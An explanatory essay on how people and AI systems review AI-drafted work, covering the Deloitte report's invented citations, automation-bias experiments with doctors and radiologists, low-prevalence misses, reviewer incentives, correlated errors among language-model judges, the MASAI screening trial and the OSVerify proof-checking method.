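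The transcript is a less dependable record than the audio, because software usually produces it. If the software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the note and the transcript will agree and both will be wrong. The audio doesn't record everything either, such as a rash the doctor saw or which knee the patient pointed to. Once the clinic deletes the recording, nobody can check the note or the transcript against it.

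### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 the Australian government commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers. Newsday (2025) reports that the government paid A$440,000 for the report, and that Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law, noticed errors in it after publication.

Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include a journalist's list of the errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it in support of a software design principle, although the journalist said the article was an argument about conditions on welfare. These errors fail the first three checks: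 whether the source exists, whether the quotation is exact, and whether the source supports the claim.

According to the department, Deloitte said staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Formatting sounds harmless, so staff may not have thought the references needed rechecking. A program could have compared the reference list before and after formatting and flagged any title that had changed. At three minutes each, someone could have looked up 100 references by hand in five hours.

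The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587, about 22% of the price. Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that its staff hadn't followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings. It may well be right, because the review was mainly about a computer system, and a law book couldn't show whether the code worked. But if a finding is just as well supported without a source, it wasn't really based on that source. Readers of the original report had no easy way to tell which findings depended on which references.

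### Work with no record to compare against

Some useful advice depends on claims that no document can confirm. Suppose a client is suing for $600,000, a trial would cost her $50,000, and the other side offers $300,000 to settle. An AI system advises her to refuse because it puts her chance of winning at 60%. On that estimate, a trial is worth 0.6 × 600,000 − 50,000, or $310,000 on average.

The lawyer can check the size of the claim against the contract, the cost against a budget, and the arithmetic with a calculator. No record can confirm the 60% chance of winning, and the advice depends on it. Going to trial is worth more than the offer only if the chance of winning is above 58.3%. At 55%, the trial would be worth $280,000 and the client should settle. Even at 60%, the client might reasonably settle, since an expected gain of $10,000 is little reward for the risk of losing at trial.

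The calculation shows the lawyer that this estimate is the number to spend time on, but it can't verify the estimate. The lawyer could write down their own estimate before looking at the AI system's, then look for comparable cases and ask which facts would change the estimate by five points.

A firm could also build the missing record by logging each estimate and the outcome of the case. If clients won about 60 of every 100 cases that the system had given a 60% chance of winning, its estimates would deserve some weight, though any one of them could still be wrong. But most lawsuits settle, so the log would mainly contain cases that went to trial, which may not be typical.

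## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps them

Reviewers may miss differences between a draft and its source even when they have the source to compare it with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues had doctors review AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in the drafts. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

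Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### How attention fails

Automation bias might lead a lawyer who doubts that a case supports a sentence to approve it anyway, on the assumption that the research tool got it right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to how people divide their limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about.

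Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. A lawyer who would have valued a claim at $250,000 may settle on $350,000 after reading a draft that puts it at $400,000, whether an AI or a junior colleague wrote the draft. An experiment could separate anchoring from automation bias by giving everyone the same draft and telling half of them that a colleague wrote it.

Fatigue builds up over a session, so a break should help. But even a rested reviewer misses more faults when faults are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this effect from the lapses in older vigilance experiments, where people could miss a brief signal by looking away. A mammogram, like a draft, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on.

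### Experiments with faulty advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
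|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The table compares results for right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

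A later pilot study did compare the same readers with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers first worked unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Among cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. But among healthy cases the tool wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Both changes would follow if readers simply called back fewer women in the second round, so the lack of a flag may not explain the whole drop in cancers found. Eye-tracking gives some support to the researchers' explanation that the tool's errors influenced readers, since they looked slightly less closely at the cancers it had missed.

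Doctors using language models make similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who saw the bad advice was probably larger.

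All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course wasn't enough to stop them from missing errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Sources can make bad advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with citations. Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when doctors were right and the AI was wrong, those who judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer kept their own answer 92% of the time, compared with 35% for those who thought at least one did.

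These two percentages come from only 25 and 23 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random. Some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking for a supporting passage beside every claim, since a reviewer who only glances at the passage may find a wrong claim more convincing.

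Other results are more reassuring. In a randomised trial of AI help for pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI help in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. That figure is low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. Pathologists adopted a wrong answer to the patient's detriment in 12 observations, or about one for every ten AI errors. That rate is still far better than the mammography results.

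People can also trust AI too little. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who had been wrong rejected correct advice about a third of the time. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies find that people distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This may partly explain why experienced radiologists were better at resisting bad suggestions, since a reviewer who rejects more advice of every kind will also reject more bad advice.

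A lawyer can check a citation by opening the case, while a radiologist usually has to judge from the image alone. Lawyers who do so might therefore be better at catching invented citations than these doctors were at catching wrong diagnoses.

### When errors are rare

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's routine work over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they were mixed with so many others that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, with half the cases showing cancer, they missed only 12%.

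All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference, since the later session took about three hours. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought a real patient was waiting. Rarity probably matters because people learn that "nothing wrong" is nearly always the right answer, so they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data, who missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common.

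If these rates applied to AI drafts, a reviewer would miss a larger share of faults as the AI improved. Suppose one system produces 500 faulty drafts in 1,000 and a much better one produces ten. The reviewer would miss 12% of the first system's faults, or 60, and 30% of the second's, or three. The reviewer would also have to read about 143 of the second system's drafts for every fault found, compared with about two of the first's.

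The better system still leaves far fewer errors. Faults became 50 times rarer, while the share that reviewers missed rose only 2.5-fold. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which that share rose fourfold over the same range, still far below 50-fold. The rarity of errors alone is therefore unlikely to make a better AI system produce worse results, although it does make review less worthwhile.

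The effect should also be weaker for some checks than for others. Noticing something odd while reading a brief gets harder when oddities are rare, but a lawyer who looks up every citation will see that a case doesn't exist however rare invented cases are. Rarity affects that check mainly because the lawyer may stop looking up citations after 200 genuine ones.

### Incentives for reviewers

Reviewers may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. In *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026), Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong argue that reviewers tend to approve whatever they receive when their employer mainly rewards speed. In another article, Fahn and Li argue that an automatic check makes this worse, because people put less effort into checking once they believe the system has already done it.

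The theory comes from Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, who model a firm that can see a worker's results but not how hard the worker tried. Suppose careful review costs the reviewer $20 more in effort than a glance and catches every fault. The firm pays the reviewer only if the output turns out to be sound. If a draft would be sound with probability q anyway, a reviewer who only glances at it still gets paid with probability q. Careful review therefore adds only 1 − q to the chance of payment, so the payment has to be at least

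20 / (1 − q)

That is $100 per draft if 80% of drafts are sound and $2,000 if 99% are. Bastani and Cachon also conclude that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In the main version of Fahn and colleagues' model, AI has a similar effect by making merely acceptable work easier to produce. They show that firms may then give up on careful work and redesign jobs around lower standards, even when this destroys value.

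The problem is much smaller if the firm can see which faults a reviewer catches. With faults in 1% of drafts, a reward of $2,000 per fault caught would also make careful review worthwhile but cost only $20 per draft on average. This calculation supports Fahn and Li's recommendation to reward the detection of errors. However, the reviewer's income would then depend on luck, and the firm would have to stop people from reporting trivial faults to collect the reward.

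The experimental evidence for these claims is thinner than the theory. Fahn and Li refer to "evidence from algorithm-assisted evaluation" without naming a study. One experiment that fits is Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly chose some recruiters to receive recommendations from AIs of varying quality. Collins explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with an AI that was right 75% of the time stayed more alert.

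*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Overall, though, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Both experiments support the claim that AI advice reduces effort, but they tested recommendations and predictions. A message saying "this draft has passed our automatic checks" might have a stronger or weaker effect.

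The claim about speed is plausible but has less direct support. *The Verification Shift* offers an argument but no data, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the role of incentives in human-AI collaboration as largely unexplored. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, larger bonuses reduced over-reliance, which suggests that pay matters. That result doesn't establish whether making reviewers answerable for errors has the same effect.

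### Forming a view before seeing the draft

Reviewers who write down an answer before seeing the AI's can still be swayed by its errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors answered first and still gave up a right answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Answering first therefore doesn't seem essential, although it may still help when the AI is wrong.

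The time it takes to form a view before reading the AI's output depends on the task. A radiologist can do it in under a minute, but a lawyer who researched the whole brief first would have no use for the draft. The lawyer can instead spend ten minutes listing the main arguments and the cases that ought to appear. This adds a sixth to a one-hour review and gives the lawyer a list to check the draft against for omissions.

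### Planting errors

An employer can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors, just as it can for an automatic test. Airports do this by projecting images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of passengers' bags, then telling the screener when one was a test. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could insert test mammograms for the same purpose.

Planted errors may also improve detection by making faults less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added test displays that contained a T and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays. They also spent about 8% longer on displays without a T. When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in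 the test displays. Planting wrong page numbers would therefore probably do little to help a lawyer notice misstated holdings.

However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each mammogram. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only one of seven remedies improved detection in an earlier series of experiments. That remedy, bursts of common targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

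Reviewers also catch more planted errors when the errors are more obvious. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted two-point errors and 55% of planted four-point errors.

Becker and colleagues added one test for every five real displays, which in an office would mean a fifth more work. One test for every 50 would add much less work but would probably do little to change what reviewers expect. Someone also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a client, for example by planting errors only in copies that nobody will send.

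### Marking doubtful passages

Software can direct the reviewer's attention to the parts most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors, six cases and three faulty recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score that combined the ratings of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The gain is about half as large as the damage faulty advice did in the earlier trial, though the doctors and the model were different. Because the doctors saw both signals together, we can't tell which one helped.

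Reviewers may stop reading whatever the software leaves unmarked, as the mammogram readers may have done when the AI flagged nothing. Suppose a brief contains ten faults and a lawyer would find six of them without help. With marks, the lawyer finds 90% of the marked faults but only 30% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks seven faults, the lawyer finds about seven on average, but if it marks only four, the lawyer finds between five and six, slightly fewer than without help. At these rates, marking helps only if it covers more than half of the faults.

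Prompts also take time to read. In the study that AuntMinnie reports, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. Explanations don't fully protect reviewers from wrong suggestions either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

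Telling reviewers how often the AI is wrong takes less work, but it could backfire when the error rate is low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures from company accounts, and the reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common. If people react the same way, which they might not, truthfully telling them that 99% of drafts are sound would reduce checking.

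### Checklists, limits on volume, and logs

A checklist stops the reviewer from relying on a general impression. It is easy to answer "no" to "Is anything wrong with this brief?", but the reviewer has to do some checking to answer "Which citation is least well supported?" Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that made a similar change. People who had to say which item most resembled the target, instead of whether the target was there, no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But the problem came back when another team had people pick an item and then decide whether it was really the target. So a lawyer using a checklist may pick out the faulty citation and still not reject it.

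Ten questions at one minute each would add ten minutes to the review, and reviewers can tick boxes without reading. Citing the page of the supporting passage takes longer than ticking a box, but it is harder to fake.

Limits on volume make most sense for reviewers who are tired or overloaded, given Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about attention. These limits are expensive. If a clinic's doctors each review 30 AI-drafted notes a day and the clinic limits them to 20, it needs 50% more doctors for the same work. Limits may also do little for a reviewer who has stopped expecting to find errors. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

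Logs take much less work, since most document software already records when someone opened a file and what they changed. A log can reveal an impossibly fast review, such as a 40-page contract approved in two minutes, but it can't show that a slow review was careful. People who know their employer counts minutes or edits can also leave a file open or move a few commas. In the EduPanel experiment, experts agreed with the AI's planted errors much less than with its correct ratings. Yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so counting revisions would barely have distinguished the two cases. Being watched may help a little. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which video recording people improved their detection overall, although they still missed more targets when targets were rare.

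Of these remedies, marking doubtful passages has the most direct support, from a randomised trial with professionals, but it helps only if the marks are accurate. Planting errors seems useful mainly as a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Without that measurement, an employer can't tell whether the other remedies work.

### Losing the skill to check

All of this assumes that an attentive reviewer would be able to recognise the error. Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that people who stop doing the work gradually lose that ability, but a model can't show how quickly this happens in practice.

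Medical Economics reports that proficiency has already declined among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. This is evidence about doing the task, not checking the AI's work, but the two skills overlap in colonoscopy because a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths unaided will also be worse at noticing one the AI missed. The overlap is smaller in other jobs. An accountant who no longer adds up columns, for example, can still check a total with a spreadsheet.

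Reviewers may also learn less when the AI is better. Collins notes that recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who used the better AI didn't improve over time, while those who used the worse AI improved both their own skills and their use of the tool. Each recruiter assessed only 44 résumés, so the result may not hold over a career. Reviewers who don't build skill could be worse at catching errors, since the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did worst when the AI was wrong. But that study compared radiologists with different years of practice and didn't test the effect of losing practice.

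The evidence for a lasting loss of checking skill is therefore limited, but a firm can guard against it without losing much time. In the earlier example where half of the AI drafts were acceptable, AI saved a lawyer 55 minutes per memo. Writing one memo in ten by hand would give up a tenth of that saving, or about five and a half minutes per memo averaged over all memos. It would also give the firm its own figures for time and faults without AI, which are needed for the break-even calculation.

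## Adding a second reader, human or AI

Even a careful reviewer misses some faults, so many firms have a second person check the work. Like a second automatic test, a second reader helps only by catching what the first missed. That depends as much on how independent the two readers are as on how skilled they are.

Suppose two readers each miss 20% of the faults in a set of AI drafts. If their misses are independent, they both miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. If they always miss the same faults, 20% still get through and the extra reading achieves nothing. More generally, the share that both miss is

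p² + rp(1 − p)

Here p is each reader's miss rate, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. With r = 0.5, 12% of the faults get past both readers.

If 100 drafts contain ten faults and each draft takes an hour to read, a first reader who catches 80% of faults finds eight, or one for every 12.5 hours of reading. A second reader with the same catch rate, whose misses are independent of the first reader's, would find another 1.6 on average, or one for every 63 hours. If the two readers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second reader would find 0.8, or one for every 125 hours. So a second reading is worth the time only where a missed fault does a lot of damage.

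A mediocre second reader can be as useful as an excellent one if the mediocre reader's misses are less correlated with the first reader's. If the first reader misses 20% of faults, a second who misses 40%, independently of the first, leaves 8% that neither catches. A second reader who misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reader's, also leaves 8%.

Two people working separately can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose nobody misses the easier half of the faults, and each reader independently misses 40% of the harder half. Each reader misses 20% overall, but together they miss 8%, instead of the 4% they would miss if all faults were equally hard. Readers who lack the same information do even worse. If a side letter changes the meaning of a contract and neither reader has seen it, adding a third reader who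 hasn't seen it won't help.

A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader independently objects to 5% of sound drafts, and one objection is enough to reject a draft, the two together reject almost 10% of sound drafts. Requiring both to object nearly eliminates the false alarms, but if each reader independently catches 80% of faulty drafts, 36% of those drafts then get through, compared with 20% for one reader. Most systems with two readers therefore need some way to settle disagreements.

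### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on second readers comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram independently, with a consensus meeting or arbitration where necessary. Most mammograms show no sign of cancer, and radiologists are in short supply.

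The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most second readings of mammograms. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the top tenth. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI support took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than standard double reading.

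| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. The counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, whose headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, the 2026 paper on these results by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, puts the interval cancer rate with AI at 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support was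 not more than 20% worse, but it did not show that it was better. An expert panel makes the same point in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose significantly. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next round, in which case earlier treatment may help. Others might never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, which makes the first explanation more likely, but longer follow-up is needed to be sure.

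The trial compared two whole procedures, so it can't show what a second radiologist would have added in the AI group. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result, and that any mammogram above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

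MASAI's findings may not apply to text. Transpara looks for one disease in images it did not make, while a language model checking a brief may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote it. A mammogram also leads to one decision, whether to recall the woman, and biopsies and a cancer registry later show whether that decision was right. A brief can be wrong in many ways, and most firms never find out which faults they missed, so they would struggle to set a risk score below which one reader is enough.

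### Different models, similar mistakes

An AI second reader costs so little that a firm could use five, but the other four add little if language models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

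Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both gave the right answer would then seem to share a mistake. Such errors would make accurate models look more alike than they are. Shared mistakes still matter for checking, however. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

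Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which gives 2.2 for this panel. However many similar judges someone added, the panel would never be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.6 votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

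With a correlation of 0.39, the two readers who each miss 20% would both miss the same 10% or so. That may be too pessimistic for professional work. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. This should happen less when the question is whether a case exists.

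Using a second model from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Judges from the same model family made more similar errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but slightly less similar errors on another.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to office work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, in new sessions containing only the finished work, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different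 one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

This is a single-author preprint, and the records for the same-model reviews contain no raw output, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, the study suggests that a firm should test a second model on its own documents before paying for it. Repeating the review with the same model looks less promising. In an earlier experiment by Song, another round by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. That is a reason to be wary of relying on three rounds of AI review, as one lawyer was tempted to do.

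A check against evidence can help where another opinion wouldn't. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with a separate verification result. This changed the panel's decision only when the vote was close, but 370 of the panel's 569 errors were in votes that weren't close. If a lawyer looks up a case and finds that it doesn't exist, the citation should be rejected even if six models have approved it. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly proposes checking claims against evidence, even after a panel accepts them, if the judges are likely to miss the same errors.

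### OSVerify

A model may also review better if someone divides the job differently. In October 2026, Nie, Ye and colleagues, in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, introduced OSVerify, which separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it matters. It works as follows:

1. A model splits a mathematical proof into two parts, then splits each of those again.
2. It searches the whole proof and each part for possible errors, and explains how each one could invalidate the proof.
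3. A confirming step takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. It does this 16 times per error.
4. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the 16 judgements call any one error serious.

The idea is that judging a specific objection is easier than searching a long argument for something wrong. The same model normally does both the searching and the judging, so any improvement comes from dividing up the work, not from a second model's knowledge.

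The researchers compared OSVerify with asking the model 16 times whether the whole proof was right. They limited the share of sound proofs that each method could reject, then measured the share of faulty proofs it caught. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model they chose because they wanted problems it couldn't reliably solve. In each cell, the first figure is for voting on the whole proof and the second is for OSVerify.

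| Set of proofs | No sound proofs rejected | Up to 5% rejected | Up to 10% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 0% / 0% | 38% / 70% | 46% / 78% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 61% / 83% | 69% / 85% | 76% / 85% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 30% / 50% | 36% / 58% | 49% / 61% |

These figures overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers set the thresholds on the same proofs they used to measure the results. In a fairer test on Putnam100, they set the threshold with 100 other correct solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of sound proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 faulty proofs and 2 of 50 sound ones, while voting rejected no proofs at all. Because the test included only 50 sound proofs, OSVerify's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

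Putnam100 also calls for caution because its sound proofs are official solutions, while AI models wrote all of the faulty ones. OSVerify may therefore have benefited from differences in style, or from official solutions in its training data. In Hard2Verify, AI models wrote both the sound and the faulty proofs, so the 85% result there is probably better evidence.

At the rates in the fairer test, OSVerify is more useful for discarding bad work than for approving good work. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and 50 are right. OSVerify would reduce the number an expert has to read from 1,000 to about 260, and would wrongly discard two of the right answers. But 82% of those 260 would still be wrong.

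Nie and colleagues keep false alarms low because correct answers to research problems are rare and valuable. A lawyer would usually prefer more false alarms and fewer false passes. But raising the target false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% in the fairer test helped OSVerify catch only two more faulty proofs. The confirming step can reject a proof only for an error that has already been proposed, so catching many more faulty proofs would probably require a better search.

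The researchers also used OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions still held after correction. In another paper, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. These cases don't show how many mistakes OSVerify overlooked, or how well the method would work on a contract, where an omission may be harder to propose as an error than a false step in a proof.

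### One tutor checking for 85 students

When many people will use the same draft, one reader can check it for all of them. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied this in a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK business school. In 2024/25, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings from the second half of the course into podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides. A named graduate teaching assistant, whom the students knew from tutorials, checked everything against the source documents and corrected what was vague or wrong. The materials were labelled "AI-generated and academically verified".

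The first half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Each year had 85 students and one exam, with 50 marks for each half:

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, first half | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Average mark, second half | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Students below 60%, first half | 6 | 16 | +10 |
| Students below 60%, second half | 20 | 9 | −11 |

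Relative to the first half, the second half therefore gained 2.34 marks, and its share of students below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, fell by 24.7 percentage points. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students. Dang and Nguyen argue that these students benefit most from having someone else tell good AI output from bad because they are least able to do it themselves.

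The study doesn't test this theory, though it is a sensible one. No students received the same materials unchecked, so the gain could have come from having podcasts and quizzes, checked or not. Students may also have spent more of their revision time on the half with new materials, which would help explain why marks in the other half fell. Without the five lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, the average gain falls to 1.56 marks and is no longer statistically significant, although the share of students below 60% still falls.

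The tutor spent about 30 minutes a week producing and checking the materials, mostly on checking, or 2.5 hours over five weeks. If each of the 85 students had instead spent five minutes a week checking them, they would have spent about seven hours a week in total. However, the 30 minutes is the tutor's own estimate, and it is surprisingly short, since listening to the ten-minute podcast would take a third of it. The study doesn't report how many errors the tutor corrected or missed, so it can't show whether half an hour was enough.

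In interviews after the exam, one student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." Another said the label made them more critical. If most students react like the first, an error the tutor misses could reach 85 people who have mostly stopped looking for errors. Dang and Nguyen recommend keeping a log of checking time and corrections, so that staff notice if checking becomes cursory while the label stays the same.

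### Revision in translation

Translation agencies had rules for second readers long before language models. ISO 17100, a 2015 international standard for translation services, requires translators to check their own work. A second person, the reviser, must then compare the translation with the original. Revisers need the same competences as translators, plus experience translating or revising in the subject area. Someone who knows the subject may also read the translation alone, but this step is optional.

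It makes sense to require the reading that compares the translation with the original. Someone who reads only the translation may notice an awkward sentence, but not a fluent one that means the opposite of the original, or a paragraph the translator skipped. A colleague who reads an AI-drafted brief without opening the cases it cites has the same problem.

ISO 17100 requires both a translator and a reviser, but it doesn't cover machine translation that a person then corrects, which translators call post-editing. A separate standard from 2017, ISO 18587, sets out how to do that and what skills a post-editor needs, but it doesn't require a second person to revise the result. An agency can therefore follow ISO 18587 with one human reader, so a client who wants two should ask for that explicitly.

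These standards describe what the profession considers good practice, not how many errors revisers catch. But they prevent a firm from claiming a second reading when the same person has looked twice.

### Arranging a second reading

The best second reader is someone likely to notice different things from the first. For the brief, a database lookup and a colleague who knows the area of law make a better pair than two language models, because the lookup finds invented cases and the colleague may notice that a relevant case is missing. Two colleagues from the same team may be less useful than their experience suggests if they learned their habits from the same partner.

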